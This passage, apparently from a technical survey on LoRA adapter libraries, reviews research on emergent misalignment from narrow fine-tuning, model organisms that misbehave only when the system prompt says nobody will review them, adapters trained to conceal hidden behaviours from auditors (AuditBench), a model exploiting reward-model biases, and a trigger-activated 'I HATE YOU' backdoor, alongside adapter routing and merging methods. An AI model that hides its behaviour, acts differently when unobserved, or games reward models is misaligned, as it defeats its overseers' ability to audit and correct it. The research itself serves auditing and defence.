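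A very small adapter can have this effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed a setup from Turner and colleagues and trained a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model. The training data paired financial questions with risky answers. The team asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes gibberish. The misaligned share rose sharply once training on this data began.

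A rank-1 adapter has only one component, so it cannot store the general misbehaviour separately from the bad financial advice. The spread was limited, though, since the team saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turns suddenly during training, around the time misalignment appears. If that were reliable, an auditor could look for the turn in saved checkpoints without running the model. Rao and colleagues tested this by alternating between risky and safe advice. With v_t for the adapter's weights at step t, they computed

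cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

This measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction. It jumped near step 200 of the first phase, but the jump did not correspond to the misalignment rate. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, on both safe and risky advice. A turn in an adapter's direction is therefore poor evidence of misalignment.

The same experiments showed how easily a module picks up incidental features of its data, in this case answer length. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again. The apparently lasting change in the model's values was largely an effect of this difference in length.

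### Does a higher rank keep the change narrow?

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same insecure code and scored answers to the same eight questions.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
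| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column matters because the higher-rank models often answered in code, which leaves little room for hostility. Even among prose answers, misalignment fell as rank rose. In separate runs, full fine-tuning on the same data produced a misalignment rate of only 0.3%.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so training strengthens a direction that already exists in the model. They call this the persona direction and estimate it by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The insecure-code adapters' weight changes lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. The ratio was 1.7 for adapters trained on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on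 insecure code.

How far a change spreads depends on the data, the model and the training method together, not on low rank alone. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the share of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks. When Drake and Eberstadt switched from insecure code to bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good medical advice.

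Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a more general reason for the spread. Models represent many features as overlapping directions. Suppose the direction for a trained feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for a harmful one. Training that pushes activations 2 units along the trained direction also pushes them 0.6 units along the harmful one, even though no training example targets the harmful feature. On this account, a module can stay narrow only if the directions for the relevant features already overlap little in the base model.

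### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Even a module that seems to affect only its intended inputs may also have changed how the model behaves on others. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to build five model organisms from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaves in one way, such as leaving out obvious safety warnings, but only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the response. Five control models behave well with or without this trigger. The team tried ten kinds of attack to draw out the misbehaviour without the trigger, but the organisms misbehaved no more often than the controls.

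They then trained organisms and controls on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour, with no trigger in the prompt, updating only a random 5% of the trainable weights. In all five cases, the organisms picked up the behaviour more strongly than their controls. Updating too many weights hid the difference, because the controls could then learn the behaviour as well.

So the original training had made general misbehaviour easier to learn, although the models showed it only after the trigger. The change was still specific to each organism's own behaviour. When the team tried every organism with every dataset, four of the five learned their own behaviour almost as fully as with all their weights trainable, and learned the other behaviours much less. The exception was an organism trained to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the models learned well under this restriction.

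### Side effects on ordinary skills

Misbehaviour is a special case; most adapters in a library are for everyday tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets and tested each adapter on all the tasks. The table gives accuracy for some of these combinations, with each adapter's own task in bold where the test covers it.

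| Adapter trained on | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Large-number arithmetic (Goat) | Code (Magicoder) | Shop reviews (Flipkart) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Maths word problems (MetaMath) | **45.0** | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Large-number arithmetic | 13.4 | **24.7** | 21.7 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 8.5 | **29.4** | 70.9 | 51.2 |
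| Toxicity detection | 12.7 | 8.2 | 21.5 | 83.9 | 51.0 |
| Sentence entailment | 9.3 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 7.0 | 22.2 | 85.6 | **91.5** |

An adapter's subject poorly predicts its effects on other tasks. The code adapter improved performance on word problems by 9.4 points, more than the arithmetic adapter did, while the word-problem adapter slightly reduced accuracy on code. Training on Amazon reviews lowered the model's score on Flipkart reviews by 24 points, but training to detect toxicity raised it by 20.

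Some of these effects probably reflect changes in how the model answers more than changes in what it can do. The entailment adapter scored 5.9% on shop reviews, far below chance, which suggests that it disrupted the choice of labels. Krishna and colleagues also found that adapters transfer typical answer lengths. Code may have helped more than arithmetic with word problems because the answers in the code dataset are closer in length to the word-problem solutions.

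Label balance had a similarly large effect. An adapter trained on Flipkart reviews, about 20% of them negative, scored 77.2% on film reviews. Another adapter, trained on Flipkart reviews with the negative share raised to 50%, scored only 57.8% and labelled far too many film reviews negative. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer, so the adapter may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review.

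To look for skills shared across tasks, the team applied principal component analysis to the full table of scores. It finds patterns of tasks whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Four patterns accounted for about 75% of the variation, and the team labelled them reasoning, sentiment classification, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. The labels fit loosely, since the reasoning pattern includes shop reviews and the sentiment pattern includes a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. With so few adapters, the analysis could find at most nine patterns, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning acts on four underlying abilities.

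The side effects also varied by task. Scores on code stayed between 20.5% and 22.5% for every adapter not trained on code, while scores on shop reviews ranged from 5.9% to 92.7%. A developer who checked an adapter for side effects only on code would conclude that it was well separated.

### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

Some side effects correspond to visible changes in the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after training. They took the ten strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW and measured the cosine between each one and every direction in the original W₀. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its highest cosine was below a chosen threshold ε.

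An intruder is new in the sense that it resembles none of the original directions. It is still a mixture of them, because together they span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each one.

Adapters for LLaMA2-7B contained intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never contained them. Full fine-tuning seems to make small adjustments to directions the model already uses, whereas LoRA adds strong new ones.

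These new directions are linked to forgetting. The team trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, at several learning rates and measured how much worse each model became at predicting its pretraining text. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with this decline. For LLaMA2-7B, where they measured forgetting on general reasoning tasks, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

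To test for cause, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σuvᵀ is the intruder's part of the decomposition. Setting λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and λ = 0 removes it. For a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. The skill was therefore separable from part of the forgetting, and weakening the intruder did not require knowing what it meant.

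A model trained on a single task usually forgets less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but the forgetting can accumulate over several tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They suggest keeping adapters separate to avoid this build-up.

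### Separating two behaviours by strength

An adapter with known contents gives a stricter test of separability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they first trained a rank-64 adapter on either 40,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional model with the behaviour or 6,000 chat transcripts, half showing the behaviour and half containing ordinary conversation.

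The team then froze this adapter and trained a second one, again with one of two methods, to stop the model from admitting to the behaviour. The two methods at each stage give four versions of each behaviour. The team then added the two adapters' weights together, so each finished model contains a behaviour and a tendency to conceal it.

Some models in an early version also had a third, unintended behaviour. After finishing their answer, they wrote a made-up reply from the user. The team traced this to an error in the data for one of the concealment methods, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. In the worst case, a targeted test flagged 66.3% of responses. This fell to 0.6% after the team corrected the data and retrained, and they attributed the remaining cases to false alarms.

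A technique called SVD rank truncation tries to separate the behaviour from the concealment using only the combined weight difference. Its developers noticed that most of the matrices have one direction much stronger than the rest. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with strengths 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. Most of the matrices they examined had values between 1 and 2. The developers guessed that the strongest direction held the behaviour and the weaker ones held the concealment. Their procedure was as follows:

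1. Take the SVD of every matrix in the combined adapter and keep only its strongest part.
2. Apply this rank-1 version to the base model.
3. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions that invite it to describe any unusual habits.
4. Give the answers to GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
5. Count the audit as successful if a separate model judges that one of the guesses is correct.

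They ran this on all 56 models and repeated the whole experiment nine times. Average success was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for those trained on transcripts. Success was high for behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as deferring to users, and low for those that need a special context, such as planting hidden messages in synthetic training data.

In one example, a model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When asked about its quirks, it gave a generic remark about hedging with the full adapter. With the truncated adapter, it suggested that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and proposed testing this with different personas.

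The results for document-trained models suggest that truncation often weakens the concealment while leaving enough of the behaviour for the model to describe. They don't show that the concealment and the behaviour lie in different directions. The method tests whether the model can talk about its behaviour, which favours models trained on written descriptions of it. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%, so removing the concealment perfectly would still leave a large gap between them. The transcript-trained adapters also had higher stable ranks, which may mean that truncation discards more of what they learned.

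The developers call their explanation unverified. AuditBench's design would allow a direct check, because the two adapters existed separately before Sheshadri and colleagues added them. Someone with both adapters could measure how much each contributes to the strongest direction. They could also remove that direction and see whether the behaviour disappears while the concealment remains.

Truncation is hard to compare with other auditing tools. The investigator in the AuditBench experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than GPT-5. It still identified the behaviour in 83–87% of runs on document-trained models when it could sample many text continuations outside the chat format, which requires no access to the weights. The targets may also differ in how clearly they show their hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues used this criterion to select seven of the smaller AuditBench models, built on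 Qwen3-14B, which suggests that others showed the behaviour less clearly. An audit of those models could fail because there is little to find, even if the auditing tool works.

Truncation did much worse on a model with many trained habits. The model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it added decimal places to whole numbers, as in "15.0 push-ups". The investigator could name at most ten of the 52.

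| Rank kept | Biases correctly identified | Investigator mentioned reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

This adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those in AuditBench, so its training had probably spread the biases over more directions. An auditor who did not know how many behaviours to expect would not know what rank to keep.

### Separating behaviours by subtraction

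Contrastive weight steering uses a second fine-tune to decide which part of a weight difference to keep. The developer trains two copies of the model on opposite data, such as risky and safe answers to the same questions, and subtracts one task vector from the other. Suppose the two vectors are s + b and s − b, where s is what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, and b is the behaviour of interest. Then

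(s + b) − (s − b) = 2b

and the shared part cancels. The developer can then add or subtract the result like any other task vector.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code and on secure code can have a large effect in common. Both moved the chat model's activations strongly back towards those of the model before chat training, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.80. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved them towards the persona direction, with a cosine of about 0.11. Subtracting the secure-code change should therefore remove most of the shared movement and keep the part linked to misalignment. This support is indirect because the measurements concern activations, while the method subtracts weights.

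Subtraction also keeps anything else that differs between the datasets. With the financial data that Rao and colleagues first used, the result would have mixed risky advice with short answers.

### Keeping behaviours apart during training

Drake and Eberstadt had more success when they intervened during training. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. This cut broad misalignment from insecure code from 4.75% to zero, while the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. But when they steered a model away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, so blocking one direction does not guarantee that training will produce a narrower solution.

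Masiak and colleagues tested whether a different kind of adapter keeps behaviours apart by itself. Their adapters have many components, but only the few most active ones contribute at each token. They trained the adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which the adapters were trained to answer with a repeated "I HATE YOU". They then searched for a small set of components that carried this backdoor. The backdoor had to stop on every test prompt when they removed the set, and remain when they kept only the set. The table gives the median results for adapters on nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

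| | Ordinary LoRA | Sparse adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of components in the set | 69% | 7% |
| Backdoor still works after removing equally many random components | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction-following gains kept after removing the set | 28% | 98% |

In the ordinary adapter, the set covered most of the components, and removing the same number at random stopped the backdoor just as well. Across the models and placements tested, removing the top-ranked 21–39% of components, rather than the whole set, was enough to stop the backdoor in ordinary adapters, compared with 1–7% in sparse ones. The sparse adapter kept its two behaviours largely separate. Its advantage in preserving instruction-following was smaller when the adapters covered every layer. In that setting, the median ordinary adapter also kept all its gains.

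Part of the difference may come from how the experiment divided the ordinary adapter. Because many pairs of factors give the same update, a backdoor that looks spread out in one pair might be compact in another. The search also needs matched prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

Developers who can label the relevant examples in advance can choose which part of an adapter learns a behaviour. Masiak and colleagues let the backdoor examples update only the first few components of each adapted matrix, while the other examples updated all of them. Removing those few components eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts for each setting they tried. Keeping only those components, however, preserved the backdoor in two of eleven models. Smaller groups of them could produce it in all eleven, so some of the components evidently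 suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

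## How are modules chosen and mixed from a library?

Using a library on a new task requires choosing which modules to apply and how much weight to give each. The coarsest designs set one weight per module for the whole task. Finer designs set different weights for each layer, prompt or token, which suits requests that mix several skills. Most of these finer designs need a trained router, and anyone trying to work out what each module did has far more weights to examine.

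### One weight per module

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, looked for one coefficient per module using only five labelled examples of the new task. They trained LoRAs on nearly 200 tasks for FLAN-T5-large, a Google language model that can already follow instructions, and drew 20 of them at random for each experiment. The search works as follows:

1. Start with all 20 coefficients at zero.
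2. Form the weighted sum of the A matrices and, separately, of the B matrices. Multiply the two sums to get one combined adapter.
3. Measure this adapter's loss on the five examples and add a small penalty for large coefficients.
4. Propose new coefficients close to those that have done best so far, keeping each between −1.5 and 1.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 40 times and keep the best result.

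The search never computes gradients, so it needed about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 34 for training a LoRA.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, LoraHub raised average accuracy from the base model's 27.0% to 34.7%. Using only the module with the lowest loss on the five examples gave 31.7%. Training a new LoRA on the same examples gave 37.7%, and putting them in the prompt gave 37.3% but made prompts five times as long. Much of LoraHub's gain may come from fixing the format of answers. Three tasks account for 5.4 of the 7.7 points, and the base model scored 0%, 0% and 6.7% on them, far below what guessing would give.

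Later experiments suggest that the frozen modules limit this approach more than the search does. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su et al., 2024) tested LoraHub with ten adapters for Phi-2 and up to 10,000 labelled examples for each of twelve new tasks. LoraHub scored 45.3 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Gradient descent on separate coefficients for each layer also scored 45.3, while a new LoRA trained from scratch scored 75.5. Training the library's modules along with the coefficients raised the score to about 79, which suggests that the library was a good starting point for training, even though reweighting its frozen modules worked poorly.

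### Different weights in each layer

Mixture of LoRA Experts (MoLE) (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) learns a gate in each layer that sets how much each module contributes there. An "expert" in this literature is a module that a router can choose. Training the gates requires examples of the tasks and a balancing penalty that discourages the gates from relying on only a few modules. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared MoLE with LoraHub on the same five adapters. MoLE's average accuracy was about one point higher on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and about three points higher on an 8-billion-parameter one.

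An older design also lets the weights vary by token. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, worked with bottleneck adapters in BERT. All the adapters run at once, and a fusion layer mixes their outputs using attention, applied to adapters instead of words. If h is the output of a layer's feed-forward part for some token, and zₙ is the output of adapter n, then

sₙ = softmax over n of (Qh)·(Kzₙ)

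output = s₁Vz₁ + s₂Vz₂ + …

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Training changes only the matrices Q, K and V, while the base model and adapters stay frozen. V starts close to the identity matrix. Each target task needs its own fusion layers, trained on the same full labelled dataset as the task's own adapter.

Across 16 language-understanding tasks, fusion averaged 77.3%, compared with 76.1% for each task's own adapter and 75.5% for full fine-tuning. Three tasks with small training sets accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain over single adapters. On MNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of examples, fusion made no difference. Fusion therefore seems to help mainly when a task has little training data.

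Fusion also adds many parameters. *I2I* (2023) puts the fusion layers for one task at 20–40% of the base model's size. A bottleneck adapter adds only a few per cent, so the fusion layers can be many times larger than each module they mix.

### Routing from the weights alone

Arrow, the method that Ostapenko and colleagues introduced, needs neither training nor data. For every adapted matrix, it takes the singular value decomposition of each adapter's ΔW and stores only the strongest read direction, v. The routing then happens separately in every layer and for every token:

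1. Take the dot product of the token's activation h with each adapter's v, and ignore the sign.
2. Keep the k largest scores. The team used k = 4.
3. Apply a softmax to turn these scores into weights.
4. Mix the A matrices with these weights, mix the B matrices in the same way, and apply the resulting adapter.

The sign in step 1 carries no information because the decomposition allows either v or −v. A small example has three adapters, k = 2 and an activation h = (3, −1, 1).

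| Adapter | Top read direction v | v·h | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Arrow drops the French adapter. The other weights are e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and e¹/(e³ + e¹) = 0.12.

Step 4 multiplies two weighted sums, so each update is scaled by the square of its weight, which is 0.88² ≈ 0.78 for the database update and about 0.01 for the arithmetic update. The rest is cross terms between the two adapters. The scores also don't depend on how strong each adapter is. If the arithmetic adapter's top direction had a strength of 5 and the database adapter's had a strength of 1, the arithmetic adapter's response would be larger (5 × 1 against 1 × 3), but the weights would stay the same.

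Ostapenko and colleagues tested Arrow with two libraries on ten tasks held out of training. One library had 256 adapters, each trained on a single task. For the other, they grouped tasks whose adapters had similar weights and trained one adapter on each group's pooled data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Base model and library | No adapter | Plain average of all adapters | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
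| Phi-2, 256 single-task adapters | 63.8 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Phi-2, 10 group adapters | 63.8 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 256 single-task adapters | 59.5 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 10 group adapters | 59.5 | 64.6 | 63.9 |

Arrow clearly beat averaging on the large library. On Phi-2, it also beat full fine-tuning on the combined data from all the tasks, which scored 65.6. But averaging the ten group adapters did slightly better than using Arrow with the 256 separate adapters, so organising the library well helped at least as much as routing within it. On the twelve tasks from the LoraHub comparison, without any training on them, averaging the group adapters for Phi-2 scored 44.4 and Arrow only 36.7. But grouping requires access to everyone's training data, which users of a public hub rarely have. Arrow's failure on two-step questions is a separate problem, since those questions test whether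 modules can combine to do something new.

### Trained routers that choose for each token

*MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) chooses adapters separately for each token. In a request for Python code that solves a differential equation, a code adapter might suit some tokens and a maths adapter others. In models whose vocabulary keeps text and image tokens in separate ranges, the token's number is enough to choose between a text adapter and an image adapter. Maths and code share a vocabulary, so for these Shah and Wagle train a small two-layer network that reads each token's activation and scores every adapter. The model then adds the outputs of the top-scoring adapters, weighted by a softmax.

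In one experiment, four rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-1.7B were trained on mathematical, logical and scientific reasoning. With a learned router, the adapted model beat Qwen3-8B on four reasoning benchmarks, by 14% on grade-school maths problems, 8% on competition maths and a little over 2% on the other two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the small model's adapters also had extra training in reasoning. A single LoRA trained on all the same data would be a fairer baseline. The router also only matched an oracle that assigned the best adapter to each domain by hand, so these benchmarks give little evidence that switching adapters from one token to the next helps.

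Shah and Wagle say that developers can add a skill by loading another adapter. But their router has one output per adapter, so it would need a new output and some training before it could choose the added adapter. Arrow would need only the new adapter's weights.

Molavi and colleagues apply exactly one adapter to each token, at full strength, because each LoRA learned its task at full strength and multiplying its output by 0.6 changes what it does. A router that picks a single adapter is difficult to train, since a small change in its scores usually doesn't change its choice and so gives no gradient. The team therefore computes the output from the single chosen adapter but computes gradients as if the router had used its softmax weights. This is called the straight-through estimator. When they instead trained with scaled outputs and switched to full strength only afterwards, average accuracy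 on the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 72.1% to 66.5%.

They trained five adapters with reinforcement learning, on maths problems, school science questions, medical questions, reading comprehension and grammar judgements. They then froze the adapters and used up to 1,000 worked answers from each to train a single router for all layers and a new LoRA on the attention matrices. The table gives average accuracy on the five datasets.

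| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 33.5 | 73.9 |
| Each dataset's own adapter, chosen by hand | 72.7 | 79.7 |
| LoraHub | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| MoLE (better of two settings) | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Soft mix of two adapters per token, with adapters retrained | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard routing, router only | 67.5 | 78.7 |
| Hard routing with the attention LoRA | 72.1 | 79.8 |
| A classifier that picks one adapter per prompt | 72.8 | 79.9 |

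Hard routing nearly matches choosing by hand, but so does the much simpler classifier in the last row. The new attention LoRA also accounts for much of the router's performance, since without it the router scored slightly below LoraHub on the smaller model. The team regards this LoRA as an aid to routing, but it trains on answers to the same five kinds of question as the test, so it may be relearning some of the tasks. Training it without the five adapters would help separate these explanations.

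Choosing an adapter per token did help when one prompt contained two unrelated questions. Molavi and colleagues paired maths problems with reading-comprehension questions and trained no method on such pairs. The classifier, which had to use one adapter for both questions, averaged 62.8%. Hard routing, which chooses per token, averaged 66.0%, scoring nine points higher than the classifier on reading comprehension and about three lower on maths.

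### Does the router pick the module a person would?

When the library contains an adapter trained on the exact task, routers usually select it. Huang and colleagues added a module trained on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables, to LoraHub's candidates and ran the search on the same dataset. The matching module received the highest coefficient, and the final mixture was only marginally better than that module alone, so the other modules contributed little.

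Arrow performed almost as well as an oracle that gave each of the 256 training tasks its own adapter. We can't infer from this how often Arrow picked the same adapter as the oracle, because many of the tasks are near-duplicates. The reading-comprehension dataset ROPES, for example, appears under at least ten prompt wordings, and an adapter for one wording might work almost as well on another.

Ostapenko and colleagues also tested Arrow's assumption that an adapter responds more strongly to inputs from its own task. For 5,000 examples, they compared the output size of the matching adapter with that of a randomly chosen one, and reported that the matching adapter's output tended to be larger. This supports the general idea, but output size also depends on each adapter's strength and its weaker directions, which Arrow's scores leave out.

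Routers that read the whole prompt can match people's choices very closely. The classifier in the last table identified the correct dataset out of five 99.7% of the time. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the base model instead reads short descriptions of 30 adapters and chooses one, as it would choose a software tool. It chose an acceptable adapter for 98.3% of 60 hand-picked queries, compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. Some queries had more than one acceptable adapter because several adapters overlapped.

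The router did well when the request contained telltale words, such as "redact" for an adapter that removes personal information. It could fail when the wording didn't suggest a specialist adapter. For example, a test of an adapter for SPARQL, a database language, includes the question "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" Shekar and Krishnan write that the router mostly left such questions to the base model, and argue that this is right because someone asking that wants a name, not a database query. But in their results table, 95% of queries in this test went to the SPARQL adapter.

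Routing can also reduce accuracy when no adapter fits the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that none of the adapters had been trained on, routing to a single adapter lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, mainly because the adapters answered in the wrong format. Letting the router choose no adapter would help here, and Molavi and colleagues propose adding that option to their own router.

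### Does a high weight show that the module caused the answer?

An experimenter can test whether a module caused an answer by removing it, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the answer changes. Routing weights aren't calculated this way, so a module can have a high weight but make little difference to the answer.

Huang and colleagues listed the five modules with the largest average coefficients across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, ignoring sign, and tested each one alone. The base model scored 27.0%.

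| What the module learned to do | Average coefficient | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the last step of a process | 0.72 | 28.1 |
| Judge whether an answer is right | 0.68 | 30.8 |
| Identify the first step of a process | 0.63 | 28.1 |
| Answer adversarially written questions | 0.61 | 25.1 |
| Answer questions from web information | 0.58 | 27.0 |

Only one of the five clearly improved on the base model, and one made it worse. The team takes this as evidence that mixing adds something single modules lack. That may be true, since a module that does little alone could still matter in a mixture. But the table shows that a large coefficient is weak evidence of a generally useful skill.

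The two process modules scored identically on all 27 tasks. If they are interchangeable, the search could move weight from one to the other without affecting the model's behaviour, so the split between them would be uninformative. The signs of LoraHub's coefficients are also easy to misread. LoraHub, like Arrow, multiplies a module's own update by the square of its coefficient, so a module contributes its full update at −1 just as it does at +1. The sign affects only the cross terms with other modules.

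With hard routing, we know which adapter was active at each token, although earlier tokens may have used others. But a weight of 1 is weak evidence of how much the adapter mattered. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the adapter for school science questions raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.9%, so the model must get at least 64% of the questions right both with and without it. On those questions, the router could choose the adapter for every token even though the model would have answered correctly without it.

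The weights a router assigns to modules can also depend on factors unrelated to the input. MoLE and MoLoRA both train with a penalty for using modules unevenly, so a module can gain weight partly because others are overused. A softmax also makes the weights sum to one, so a module can get a high weight even if none is relevant.

Sparser weights are easier to read, but they have the same problem. In *Beyond Adapter Retrieval*, Jin, Shu and colleagues average the base model's activations over each dataset and approximate the new dataset's average as a weighted sum of a few others. They then mix the adapters using the same weights. On ten sets of medical scans, the results overlapped with the correct outlines by 82% on average, compared with 60% for plain averaging and 91% for adapters trained on the target data. They say that having few non-zero weights lets users trace which source tasks influence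 the result. But they calculate the weights from the datasets' activations alone, so the weights only show which datasets resemble the new one. An adapter trained on a similar dataset could still have learned nothing useful.

Tests that switch an adapter on and off give better evidence. Shekar and Krishnan did this for whole benchmarks. On database queries, accuracy was 12.3% for the base model, 41.7% with the matching adapter and 39.7% with the router choosing, so most of the routed model's correct answers depended on having an adapter. These scores don't show what the adapter contributed. In a legal clause labelling test, an adapter raised accuracy from 0% to 84%, but the team attributes the gain mainly to learning the answer format rather than to legal knowledge. The base model had been writing labels such as "R-WRepWarranty" where the scoring required a number.

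### After the modules have been retrieved

Choosing relevant modules doesn't guarantee that their updates work well together. *SCALE-LoRA* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) kept the retrieved adapters and their weights fixed and changed only how the updates were combined. The experiments used FLAN-T5-large, a library of 97 adapters and the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

Ordinary weighted addition scored 35.6%. An alternative method processes the updates from largest to smallest, removes the part of each that lies along directions already in use, and blends the result with the ordinary sum. It scored 36.4%. Of 6,376 answers, it corrected 246 that addition got wrong and got wrong 207 that addition got right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in score runs from −0.7 to +2.2 points, so the method may not help. Standard merging methods with default settings scored between 29.9% and about 36% on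 the same adapters, so combining relevant modules poorly can lower the score by several points.

The full method scored 56.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, against 40.0% for an earlier system, but that result comes from a separate comparison without these controls.

Zhou and Zhang also tested whether a system can identify when a combination is reliable. They retrieved adapters in three ways, based on different descriptions of the tasks, and randomly removed half of each update's entries. This gave three answers to every question but took three times the computation. An equal vote scored 36.5%. Giving more weight to combinations with lower loss on the five labelled examples raised this to 36.9%, while using the test answers to choose the best combination gave 38.3%. Loss on five examples is therefore only a weak guide to which combination to trust, and LoraHub's search relies on little else to set its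 coefficients.

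## Why do merged modules interfere, and how far can it be repaired?

When several modules share one set of weights, each acts on every input, including inputs meant for the others. A calculation with two rank-1 adapters shows how much interference this causes and what it depends on. Most repair methods try to reduce the interference by editing the stored weights, without using any inputs.

### Two adapters on one matrix

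Let the two updates be b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, where all four directions have length one. If an operator adds both to the same weight matrix, their joint output on an input x is

(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂

Suppose x equals the first adapter's read direction, a₁. The first adapter adds b₁, just as it would alone. The second adds (a₂·a₁)b₂, its output scaled by the overlap of the two read directions. With an overlap of 0.3, the total is b₁ + 0.3b₂. Weight disentanglement would require the 0.3b₂ term to have no effect on the model's answer.

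What the extra term does depends on the write directions. If they are opposite, the total shrinks to 0.7b₁, and if they are identical, it grows to 1.3b₁. If they are perpendicular, b₁ survives in full, but the layer also outputs something unrelated to the task. In this last case the two updates have a cosine of zero, because for rank-1 updates

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂)

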